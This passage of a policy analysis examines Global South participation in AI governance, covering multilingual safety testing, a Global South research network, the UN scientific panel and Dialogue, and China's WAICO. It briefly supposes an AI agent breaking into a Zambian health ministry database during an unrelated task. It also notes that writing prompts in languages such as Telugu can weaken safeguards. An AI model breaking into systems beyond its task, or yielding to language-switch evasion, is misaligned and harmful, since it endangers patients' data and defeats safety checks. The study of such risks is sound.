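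The network's own tests support part of each argument. In 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise in which members tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay, Telugu and Farsi. Safeguards against harmful requests were generally somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. Critics were right that tests in English miss real problems, but the institutes have not ignored other languages. The finding also matters for catastrophic risks, since a criminal could try to get around a safeguard by writing in Telugu. However, the exercise used translated prompts about subjects such as crime and privacy, and was not designed to catch the mistake in Sibande's example. Testing a model also cannot show whether a rejected borrower can appeal.

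AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, make the two kinds of risk harder to separate. Suppose an American company's agent broke into the Zambian health ministry's database while working on an unrelated task. Testing what the model could do might have revealed the danger before the company used it. The network's members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance, according to AISI.

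Orembo's argument about institutions would also apply. Zambia does not belong to the network, and its ministry might learn of the break-in only if the company chose to report it. Patients there would need both good tests before release and Zambian officials who could detect a break-in and demand answers.

Asking who can prevent each kind of harm could settle much of this disagreement. Developers can build safeguards against weapons requests into a model before release, so one good test can protect both Malawi and Britain. A Kenyan regulator is better placed to deal with a Kenyan bank that misuses credit scores, although it may need money and training from abroad. Failures in local languages require cooperation, because local speakers are best at finding them and the developer usually has to fix them.

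Language testing is therefore the most promising way for the institutes to respond to their critics, because it would help people in developing countries and strengthen the work on severe risks. Some other demands would not do both. Thigo wants safety to include misinformation and damage to water and the environment at every stage from mining minerals to the finished model. These are real harms, but a testing institute with a few dozen specialists would probably do its work badly if it had to cover all of them.

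### A research network for the Global South

Some of the critics have begun to collect the missing evidence themselves. On 20 February 2026 they launched the Global South AI Safety Research Network in New Delhi, which its founders already called the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The founders include Digital Futures Lab and a research centre at IIT Madras, both in India, ITS Rio in Brazil, and the Global Center for AI Governance. The members are research and civil society organizations, so governments have no votes in the network.

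Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, announced five projects for the first year:

- tests of AI models in several languages
- a classification of harms related to gender, for use in a database of incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs
- an assessment of whether AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other health workers

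The guidance for buyers may have the most immediate effect, because it uses a power governments already have. A health ministry could refuse to buy a chatbot until the company showed that it worked in patients' languages. Tests may change little if failing them has no such consequence. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant told the meeting that companies face "no penalty of not being safe" and will not give safety enough attention until they do.

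The network will have to choose a few languages and uses to test where mistakes are most dangerous, and medical advice is an obvious candidate. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and the Masakhane African Language Hub is building data for 50 of them. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft pointed out that evaluators also have to repeat tests after a product's release, because its behaviour may change.

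The network will also have to protect its independence. India's government promised support, and Microsoft, whose products the network may want to evaluate, committed to invest in infrastructure and share data. Neither offer is improper, and the network could hardly work without computing power. But officials in Accra may ask whether its results reflect Indian priorities or a company's interests, as they might ask whether the testing institutes serve the US government. Publishing its funding and test methods would help address these concerns.

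Thigo called the network "timely but also late" and proposed regional branches, a yearly exercise to find weaknesses in models, and a separate safety report for the Global South. Orembo would prefer an African safety institute under the African Union, since most of the continent's 54 countries cannot afford their own. Such an institute could pool scarce experts and speak for governments, which a group of research organizations cannot do. However, South African elites had little confidence in the African Union.

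Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned that several AI safety networks were starting at the same time, in Africa, in China and at the UN. A small ministry could easily spend more time attending their meetings than testing AI systems.

### How much does inclusion achieve?

Before Bletchley, Adan argued that developing countries are more likely to stay committed to an agreement if they take part early enough to change features that would put them off later. She also warned that China would attract countries that the West left out. Brazil and Kenya both attended Bletchley but still joined the Shanghai organization, a Chinese project, in 2026. Adan could fairly answer that one invitation is not the sustained involvement she had in mind, but that would make her prediction harder to test.

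Small groups have also been slower than expected, although she listed speed among the arguments for exclusive talks. The testing network has only ten members and its advice is not binding, yet it took about twenty months to finish its first guidance document. Adding a few countries might not have slowed it much.

Podar and colleagues make a similar case for inclusion with examples from other fields, of which the strongest is toxic waste. In the 1980s companies shipped dangerous waste from rich countries to poor ones with weaker laws, until governments negotiated the Basel Convention to control the trade. An AI company could likewise try out a risky medical product in a country where no regulator is likely to object. The receiving countries would often notice first and would have the strongest reason to enforce a common rule.

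Some of their other examples are less convincing. In 2008 Chinese milk powder containing melamine, a toxic chemical, harmed about 300,000 children. Nearly all of them were in China, and 24 countries protected themselves with import bans. Podar and colleagues see the case as proof that weak regulation in one country endangers all the others, but it supports the need for competent national regulators at least as much as the need for global talks.

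They also cite the UN's 2018 compact on migration to show that agreements lose legitimacy without broad support. But developing countries took part in the negotiations, and the governments that stayed out included the United States, Australia and Hungary. The compact is therefore better evidence that an inclusive agreement can lose the support of rich countries, a serious risk for any AI agreement that needs the United States.

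Kenyan mobile money shows what inclusion can add. The payment service M-PESA lifted an estimated 194,000 households out of poverty, but it also exposed people to new kinds of fraud and opaque prices. Officials who have dealt with these problems know things about AI-assisted fraud that an evaluator in London may not. That experience would help little with a test for biological weapons, so the value of another country's expertise depends on the risk.

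Podar and colleagues asked rich countries to find out within six months what prevents developing countries from creating safety institutes, and to begin carrying out plans within two years. They wrote shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, and by July 2026 the testing network had gained no new members. Paying Kenyan or Bangladeshi evaluators for several years, and giving them computing power and a part in designing the tests, would cost more than inviting another government to a summit, but it would come closer to what Thigo and Orembo are asking for.

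## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

A government needs an invitation to attend an AI summit or join the testing network, but it has a right to take part in the UN's work on AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The G77 supported both but did not get the influence over the panel that it had asked for. The United States opposes the panel.

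### A panel of individuals and a yearly meeting

An advisory group that Guterres convened in 2023 proposed both bodies, and governments agreed to them in principle in September 2024, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Negotiators needed eleven more months to settle the details, which appear in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025).

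The panel consists of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they represent neither their governments nor their employers. Each year they summarize existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in a report that should help policymakers without telling them what to do. They can also publish shorter briefs on single topics, but they do no research of their own. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who report to the General Assembly up to twice a year.

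The Dialogue lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Companies, researchers and campaign groups take part alongside governments. The panel presents its report there, and the Dialogue's two co-chairs write a summary. The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules.

The General Assembly provided no new money for either body and asked the Secretary-General to staff them from existing resources. It also encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily and publicly, for example by paying for people from developing countries to travel. A ministry that can't afford the flight gains little from a right to attend, and in April 2026 the Group of 77 (2026) stressed that its members needed this travel support.

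### Independence from governments, companies and the UN

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the G77, writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. He says the Global North opposed any channel for government influence and largely prevailed. The Secretary-General chooses the candidates and only has to give "due consideration" to government nominees.

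Both sides had good reasons. Governments know their countries' problems well, and ministers are more likely to use a report that addresses those problems. But a few governments can use formal control to delay a report, as the climate panel's dispute over its timetable shows.

Negotiators agreed much more easily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. They also wanted to protect it from the UN's own agencies, which Oweke says compete with one another for mandates and donors. Member states didn't want to leave the panel's secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, so they asked for staff from across the UN. The office still coordinates the secretariat, with people from the UN's telecommunication and education agencies. The UN says that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work and that no UN official reviews or approves the findings.

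Governments could not agree on rules of procedure for the AI panel, so the resolution contains hardly any. The panel's members had to work out their own, whereas governments jointly decide such rules for the climate panel.

The panel's co-chairs are Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. They explained the panel's methods to the General Assembly in June 2026 (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members divided into seven working groups and could attend any group's meetings. The whole panel met weekly, and a small editorial group, also open to all members, handled urgent decisions. Each member could approve the report or have a disagreement noted in it, but could not block it. No member recorded a disagreement.

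These methods allowed 40 people who had mostly never worked together to finish a report in less than five months. But Ressa acknowledged a drawback. Because the members were looking for agreement, the most disputed findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and she called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's task as documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus. A report that leaves out disputes because members couldn't settle them doesn't fully document the disagreements.

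Britain urged the members in February to publish their procedures. In June it asked how panel members and outsiders had shared the drafting, and whether the members would publish their methodology. The co-chairs did not say at the meeting whether they would. Published procedures would matter more if the members disagreed. For example, if several African members objected to a chapter and the majority kept it, officials in their countries would want to see a rule that existed before the dispute.

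### Forty members from 2,600 applicants

The UN invited applications in September and October 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, about 65 for each place. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN's digital office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. The resolution required him to balance the list by region and gender and to choose no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation.

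On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote, for reasons that could range from doubts about the panel to an absent delegate. At least 59 of the votes in favour must have come from the G77 and China, since at most 58 countries outside the group could have voted yes.

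The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and objected to UN attempts to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate anything, so the objection makes more sense as a worry that governments could later base rules on its findings. The Inquirer reported that a US delegate named Lovelace also criticized "the nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the panel's members. This criticism has some merit, since UN offices assessed the candidates and the General Assembly then voted on the list as a whole.

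Ukraine's abstention illustrates the problem with voting on a whole list. Its delegate supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank. Ukraine could not reject him without also withholding its support from the other 39 members.

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives each expert's nationality and main positions. The table sorts the experts by UN regional group, with Türkiye under Western Europe.

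| UN regional group | Members | G77 nationals | G77 nationals with university posts in Europe or North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Western Europe, North America and others | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 17 | 7 |

Citizens of G77 countries hold 17 of the panel's 40 seats (43%), but the G77 makes up more than two-thirds of the UN's members. Chinese citizens hold another two seats. The Western group has nearly twice as many experts on the panel as Africa, though it has about 30 countries and Africa has 54. Even so, developing countries are far better represented on the panel than among the International AI Safety Report's writers.

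The panel looks less diverse by workplace. Only about a third of its members work mainly in the Global South, even counting China, which is a smaller share than among the current climate assessment's authors. The Senegalese member teaches at Princeton, the Egyptian at ETH Zürich and the Nigerian at Dalhousie University in Canada. They may still know their home countries very well. Ressa, who has a post at Columbia University and a news company in Manila, told governments that many members move between countries as she does. But authors on the climate panel were more receptive to comments from a country where a colleague worked. If the same is true of the AI panel, officials in Washington and London have an advantage over officials in Dakar.

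Governments also tend to treat members as their own representatives, even though the resolution says members serve in a personal capacity. In June the delegates of Brazil, Poland and the United Arab Emirates all said they were pleased that a compatriot was on the panel. Brazil's government had distrusted the Brazilian scientists on the climate panel in the 1990s, so its praise for Teresa Ludermir, who works at a university in Pernambuco, is encouraging. But most countries have no compatriot on the panel.

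### Is the panel too close to industry?

Four panel members work for American technology companies: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse for Microsoft, Joëlle Barral for Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel for Meta and Silvio Savarese for Salesforce. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of industry influence with these members, and notes that critics have accused some of the companies of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. Other members also have business ties, such as Jian Wang, who founded the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud.

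Governments on both sides of the earlier argument worried about this. The EU asked the co-chairs how they managed conflicts of interest. Pakistan asked for safeguards against the influence of large technology companies, and Uganda wanted the panel to remain "unswayed by competing national or commercial monopolies".

Ressa addressed Oweke by name in answering his question about whether science could stay independent of politics and industry. She said the panel had felt pressure from both. She listed its safeguards: members must keep their disclosures of interests up to date, the panel restricts access to its documents and meetings, and people who support its work have limited roles. She distinguished interest from interference, and said it was healthy for companies and governments to watch the panel closely.

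These precautions are sensible, and four members out of 40 can't impose a conclusion. Those four may also understand how companies build and test AI better than a university professor does. But the checks Ressa described operate mostly inside the panel, so an official in Kampala can't judge whether a member's shares or salary matter unless the disclosures are public.

Removing the four company staff would make the panel more independent of industry but leave it with fewer people who work in Africa. One of the four, Tadesse, is an Ethiopian who runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, and only two of the panel's eight Africans work mainly for a university in Africa.

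Most of the industry's influence probably comes through the research the panel reads. Oweke points out that companies fund much AI research, and that this funding favours commercial uses over the study of social effects. The panel noted in July that companies run many of the safety assessments of their own systems, according to The Next Web (2026). Even a panel of 40 professors would have to rely on the same studies.

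The panel also relies on the International AI Safety Report. Ressa called it an important source and said the panel had used its summary of AI's risks. This saves time and avoids duplication, which Britain had asked about. But it means that a UN panel with members from every region takes part of its account of the risks from a team based mostly in the United States and Britain.

### What the panel has published

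The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and at 59 pages it was far shorter than a climate assessment. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, the panel warned that AI's benefits would not be shared fairly unless governments invested in infrastructure, skills and institutions. The Next Web reports a warning that poorer countries may be unable to build, inspect or audit systems they increasingly depend on. The panel also counted more than 40 existing sets of AI rules and ethical guidelines, and found that their effectiveness had rarely been tested.

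The co-chairs told governments that the report also covered concentration of power, children's rights, cyberattacks, and AI agents that act without constant human supervision. Bengio said scientists do not yet know how to make sure such agents follow instructions. The panel has thus treated severe risks and unequal access as parts of one subject, whereas the AI summits shifted their focus from severe risks to access between 2023 and 2026.

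In November 2026 the panel followed with a report on capacity building. According to *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026), the report's main finding was that access to AI tools is not enough without trained workers, reliable infrastructure, local data and institutions that can evaluate the technology. From April to June 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South. About two billion people were still offline.

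The panel favoured adapting existing systems for farming, health, education and public services, which costs much less than developing the most powerful models from scratch. Because models perform considerably worse in many African languages than in English or French, it advised governments to test them in local languages and dialects before using them in public services. The Global South AI Safety Research Network wants to make similar testing possible. A health ministry in Malawi could follow the panel's advice without waiting for an international agreement, if it had someone to do the testing.

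In June, Ressa listed briefs the panel had discussed on subjects such as the environment and child safety, but did not mention capacity building. The G77 and China pressed for more attention to capacity building at the same meeting, and the report appeared five months later. The panel may have been responding to them, or it may have already planned the report, since one of its working groups covered capacity building from the start.

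### Should the panel make recommendations?

At the June meeting, the G77 asked whether the panel's report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". It wanted to know how to secure fair access to AI, pay for infrastructure, transfer technology and deal with barriers such as patents. China also asked for practical recommendations. India supported the G77's statement, but in its own remarks it warned the panel against prescribing policy and asked it to keep strictly to its mandate. It also asked the panel to give AI's opportunities as much attention as its risks.

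Bengio replied that the panel does not make recommendations, because that would quickly politicize it. He said governments should weigh the evidence at the Dialogue according to their own values. This is a reasonable reading of the resolution, which governments adopted by consensus. But a country with few specialists may not know how to act on a finding that it lacks computing power, while a country with a large AI ministry can work out the policy itself.

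The panel can partly meet both demands by comparing the results of different policies. If it found that shared regional data centres had cost African universities less than separate national ones, it could report this without telling any government to build a shared centre. The November report already comes close to giving advice, and Boechat says it recommends particular steps.

The South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries in Geneva, has published more detailed requests. Danish (2026), in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, a paper that gives the author's own views, urged the panel to concentrate on three subjects:

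- how AI affects developing economies, including how much value companies gain from these countries' data and whether profits come from replacing workers
- who has access to AI and who shares in its benefits, and whether existing arrangements for sharing them work
- which international forums discuss AI rules and safety, and whether developing countries' priorities get a fair hearing there

The request for a map of forums is the easiest to meet, since the panel can work from public documents. The map would help a small foreign ministry decide which meetings to send its few experts to. Putting a value on exported data is much harder. The panel can only summarize existing research, so a question that matters to Ghana may go unanswered because nobody has funded a study. Indonesia pointed out in June that research from developing countries is scarce, and asked the panel to work with more researchers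 there. Bengio said the panel might set up a way to consult outside experts, but this would not fund new studies.

### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. By comparison, about 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit.

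The Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where they saw agreement emerging. The first was that AI could do much for development if countries weighed its risks and built capacity. The second was that gaps in infrastructure, data and skills still determined who benefited. The third was that governments had to protect human rights, and children in particular, and the fourth was that no government or company could govern AI alone. Governments are unlikely to object to any of these points, none of which obliges anyone to spend money or change a policy.

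Participants disagreed about more specific matters. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared the governments' statements and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights while the G77, Japan and Türkiye did not. Uruguay, which also delivered the G77's statement, mentioned human rights only when speaking for itself. Participants also said little about which forum should stop AI from endangering peace and security. *Dialogue as Governance* describes access to AI as the most promising subject for actual commitments.

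The Group of 77 (2026) had brought a similar view to Geneva. It called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for lasting support for universities, regulators and research centres instead of isolated training courses. It also asked for money, but only through "voluntary financing options". Voluntary financing would commit rich countries to less than the ozone fund, to which they owe fixed shares, and would expose AI programmes to the shortages that developing countries complain about at the nuclear agency.

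The G77 endorsed safe and trustworthy AI and human oversight, but added that countries need practical support to put these principles into effect. A principle that requires a data protection office is of little use to a government that can't afford one.

### What governments say they want

The demand for a central UN role goes well beyond the Dialogue. In July 2025, seven weeks before the General Assembly created the panel, the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement in Rio de Janeiro. They called for the UN to be at the centre of global AI governance and defended each country's right to regulate AI under its own laws. A year earlier, African Union ministers had endorsed a continental AI strategy. It treats AI mainly as a means of development, with investment in data, computing power and skills,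 and also encourages African governments to help make global rules.

In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre said that discussions of AI governance would be legitimate "only if they enable the Global South to participate substantively" and give it an equal voice. It wanted developing countries to help set safety approaches and evaluation methods as well as development policy. It also asked for a global AI fund, control over national data, and compulsory sharing of knowledge and technology. Compulsory sharing goes further than anything governments have agreed to so far, and the companies that own the technology would resist it.

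The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance, two coalitions of civil society groups, declared in *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) that "the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy" because it lets powerful companies act with impunity. They wanted publicly owned computing power and a rule, familiar from climate negotiations, that countries with more responsibility for a problem should do more about it. The groups do not speak for governments, which have not adopted this language as a bloc.

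At the UN meetings of September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI, up from only five delegations four years earlier, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). At a Security Council session on AI, the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards and norms they had no adequate part in creating. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke at the same session and urged governments to cooperate.

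The Security Council's own structure supported her point. The Democratic Republic of Congo has a temporary seat, but most developing countries have none, and the five permanent members can veto the Council's decisions. Guterres said that developing countries should have an equal voice on AI, as on climate change. US President Donald Trump dismissed concerns about AI's risks as a "hoax", so his government is unlikely to accept rules from any UN body.

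Many of the governments that ask for a greater say in global rules also want those rules to leave them freedom. The G77 insists on "policy space", meaning its members' freedom to choose their own policies. The Arab Group told the panel's co-chairs that every state has a sovereign right to develop its own AI policy, and the South Centre prefers compatible national rules to uniform ones. Diplomats who criticized the Security Council often wanted it to be stronger, but there is little sign that these governments want a stronger international body for AI. The exceptions mostly concern products from abroad. Nepal complained that it inherits AI systems with no international mechanism for assessing them, and Kenya called for independent oversight so that regulators could trust the systems they test. Both governments might welcome an international body that inspected foreign developers, but that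 doesn't mean they would agree to inspections at home.

### Seats, influence and authority

Uganda's delegate said in June that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems. This supports the former nuclear agency specialist's doubts about the value of seats for countries that lack expertise at home. A Ugandan computer scientist sits on the panel, but she does not work for the ministry in Kampala that has to decide whether to buy a system.

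Members from developing countries seem to have affected the panel's work. Ressa said they had a strong voice and pushed the discussion towards AI's opportunities, although as a co-chair she has an obvious reason to say so. The panel's attention to languages and capacity building also suggests that they had influence. Better evidence would be a case in which they changed a conclusion that most of the other members had at first supported, but the panel debates in private, so outsiders would probably not hear of one.

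The panel's lack of authority is partly why governments accepted it so easily, since they can ignore a report they dislike. The votes and praise therefore show very little about whether the same governments would accept a UN body that could demand information or enter a data centre.

Developing countries have also not yet had to accept an unwelcome finding from the panel. The G77 said in July that the preliminary report confirmed "many of the concerns consistently raised by developing countries", which makes the panel easier to trust. A harder test could come over models that anyone can download. The South Centre wants more of them because they free countries from dependence on a single company. If the panel concluded that publishing the most capable models was too dangerous, developing countries would have to decide whether they still trusted its judgement.

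Governments will have another chance to change the panel in September 2027, when the General Assembly reviews the panel and the Dialogue and may decide whether they continue on their present terms. Before that, the second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Before it meets, the co-chairs must lead governments to "common understandings" on their priorities for AI governance, although governments still disagree about its scope and form.

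The G77 could use the review to ask again for a larger part in nominating experts, or for a formal way to propose questions to the panel. It has enough votes to win if its members stay together, but India's warning against politicizing the panel suggests that they might not. A narrow victory could also lose the panel the support of European governments, which said when they welcomed it that its independence would be essential to its legitimacy. A right to propose questions would be easier for them to accept than a right to approve the answers, and it would let small countries raise problems that existing research has missed.

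## The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai

A month before the General Assembly created the UN's scientific panel on AI, China proposed an international AI organization. CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster, dates the proposal to 26 July 2025. Twenty-nine governments signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). By November it had 38 founding members, most of them developing countries.

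### What the agreement provides

WAICO is independent of the UN but follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Any state can join, whereas the testing network has not published a way to apply. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups.

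SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, lists three priorities:

- building AI capacity through training, joint research and exchanges on policy
- matching countries that need AI products with suppliers, and supporting open-source software
- helping the UN to play a larger part in AI governance

In 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, said the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. China has since put training first, which suits governments that have asked for practical help and postpones arguments over whose guidelines to adopt.

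SESEC's summary of the agreement gives neither the Council's voting rule nor a formula for sharing costs. A small member would learn most about its influence from those two rules. Suppose each of the 38 members has one vote and China pays 70% of the budget. Twenty members could outvote China on a training programme, but China could then decline to fund it. If votes were proportional to contributions, China could win every vote alone. The UN limits its dependence on any one funder by capping each member's share of its regular budget at 22%, though late American payments have left it short of cash.

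WAICO's members were still settling its leadership in August. In November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described getting the organization up and running as work to be done, according to a Xinhua news agency report, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026).

### Safety, standards and inspection

The agreement aims to steer AI in "a beneficial, safe and fair direction", and SESEC adds that the organization is meant to reduce risks. But SESEC doesn't mention testing AI models or inspecting data centres, and neither does RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a short summary by a telecommunications body of former Soviet states.

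The Council could use its working groups to develop tests. Inspections would be much harder to add, because the organization's principles include respect for national sovereignty. States can consent to inspection without giving up that principle, as most members of the nuclear treaty have done. But an inspectorate would achieve little unless China and Russia opened their own facilities to it.

The most demanding function that RCC lists for WAICO is harmonizing technical standards and making different countries' systems work together. Common standards could help a hospital in Lusaka compare a Chinese product with a Brazilian one, but they could also lock the hospital in to one country's cloud companies if they required a data format that only those companies supported. Standards could also include safety tests, so WAICO could affect safety without employing inspectors.

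Staff at a testing laboratory in Shanghai could easily examine Chinese models but not the leading American ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic have barred users in mainland China. Members such as Brazil and Kenya could test both at home. A working group that relied on their laboratories would produce more even-handed results, but few members have such laboratories.

### Who signed and who did not

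AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported that the first signatories included ten African countries as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. In November Guo gave the total as 38 but did not name the additional country.

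Of the 37 signatories in August, 29 belonged to the G77, but they were only 22% of that bloc. Thirteen of Africa's 54 countries had signed, and Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Mexico had not. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's land and population. Their share of the population is closer to 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

The table compares nine large developing countries. Several of them belong to BRICS, the group of large emerging economies.

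| Country | Signed in Shanghai by August 2026 | Attended Bletchley in 2023 | In BRICS by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Africa | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ethiopia | Yes | No | Yes |
| India | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nigeria | No | Yes | No |
| Egypt | No | No | Yes |
| Philippines | No | Yes | No |

### Why governments might have joined

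Some official statements about WAICO concern relations with Beijing more than the organization's rules. Xinhua reported that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said he appreciated China's leadership in creating WAICO. *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Казаков, 2026) reports that Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, described AI as an additional area of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing. Neither statement gives a reason for Lesotho or Brazil to join.

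Indonesia and Brazil may have seen WAICO mainly as a source of technology for their economies and public services, judging by the ministers they sent to sign. Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs. Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for management and innovation in public services, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). This is weak evidence because Shanghai's annual AI conference opened the next day, and some ministers may have been travelling there anyway.

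Exclusion from Western forums explains less of why governments joined WAICO than China's emphasis on it suggests. Three of the eleven G77 members invited to Bletchley had signed in Shanghai by August (27%), compared with 26 of the 123 that Britain did not invite (21%). If exclusion from that summit had driven governments to Shanghai, the uninvited countries should have signed at a higher rate. The comparison is rough, because Britain invited large countries that China also had more reason to court, and an invitation to one summit did not bring a seat in the testing network. Still, four governments were adding WAICO to forums they already belonged to. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia were members of the Global Partnership on AI, which is linked to the OECD, and SESEC calls WAICO a counterpart to it oriented towards developing countries. Kenya was in the testing network.

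Respect for sovereignty has a clearer appeal to some members. WAICO's principles also include respect for "civilizational diversity", which Chinese diplomats use to mean each country's freedom to interpret common values in its own way. Russia, Iran and Cuba, long under American sanctions, have good reason to prefer a body that promises not to interfere in their affairs. But sovereignty matters just as much to India, which did not sign, and WAICO has no inspectors, so it would not threaten any country's sovereignty even without that promise.

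China's offer of 5,000 training places over five years is modest. If the 29 G77 signatories shared all of them equally, each would get about 34 a year. That could transform a small ministry in Lesotho but would make little difference in Indonesia. Xi also made the offer to developing countries in general, so unless China reserves places for members, a government does not need to join the organization to benefit.

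Matching buyers with suppliers could be worth more, mainly to China. Xinhua valued China's core AI industries at about $175 billion in 2025 and counted more than 6,200 AI companies. No other member has an industry of that size, so a Zambian ministry looking for software to read X-rays would mostly find Chinese sellers. It might get a good product at a low price. The best freely downloadable models are also Chinese, and a country that runs one on its own computers depends less on the supplier than one that rents access. It would still depend on others for chips and newer models.

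Economic dependence on China could make governments reluctant to refuse an invitation, as in Laos, which owes China roughly half of its external public debt. But dependence is too widespread to explain who signed and who did not. China is the largest trading partner of the Philippines, Thailand and Singapore, none of which had signed by August, and the largest source of imports for Nigeria and Egypt. Security ties better explain why the Philippines had not signed, since it is an American ally and has a dispute with China over the South China Sea. Vietnam has a similar dispute but no alliance with the United States, and it signed. However, it sent only its embassy's acting head, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

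BRICS membership correlates more closely with signing than an invitation to Bletchley does. Of the nine countries besides China that belonged to BRICS in July 2025, six had signed, and India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had not. Governments that already worked closely with Beijing were apparently more willing to work with it on AI.

India's absence fits its rivalry with China. The two countries' soldiers fought a deadly border clash in 2020. India had also presented itself as the Global South's leader on AI at its own summit five months before the signing in Shanghai. Yet India joins institutions that China leads. It is the second-largest shareholder in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded and which has lent India billions of dollars. WAICO, by contrast, offers mostly training, which India can provide for itself and already gives to other countries.

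Nigeria's absence is harder to interpret because the country did not sign the New Delhi declaration either. A shortage of officials or a change of priorities would explain both absences just as well as any view of China would.

The most plausible general explanation is that governments gave up little by signing. They could please China, gain a chance at training and contracts, and stay in every other forum. Georgia and Serbia, both candidates to join the European Union, signed under these conditions. Other reasons probably mattered more to particular members, such as sovereignty for Iran and economic dependence for Laos.

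### What stronger evidence would look like

Under the law of treaties, a government that has signed but not ratified an agreement must avoid defeating its purpose, but does not yet have to carry it out. Russia's government ratified the organization's agreement in November 2026, less than two weeks after China. Neither ratification is strong evidence of opinion in the Global South, since China created the organization and Russia is China's close partner.

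Ratification by Brazil or Kenya would be more informative, but a delay would not necessarily mean a loss of interest. Both governments need their parliaments' approval, whereas Russia's prime minister could accept the agreement by decree.

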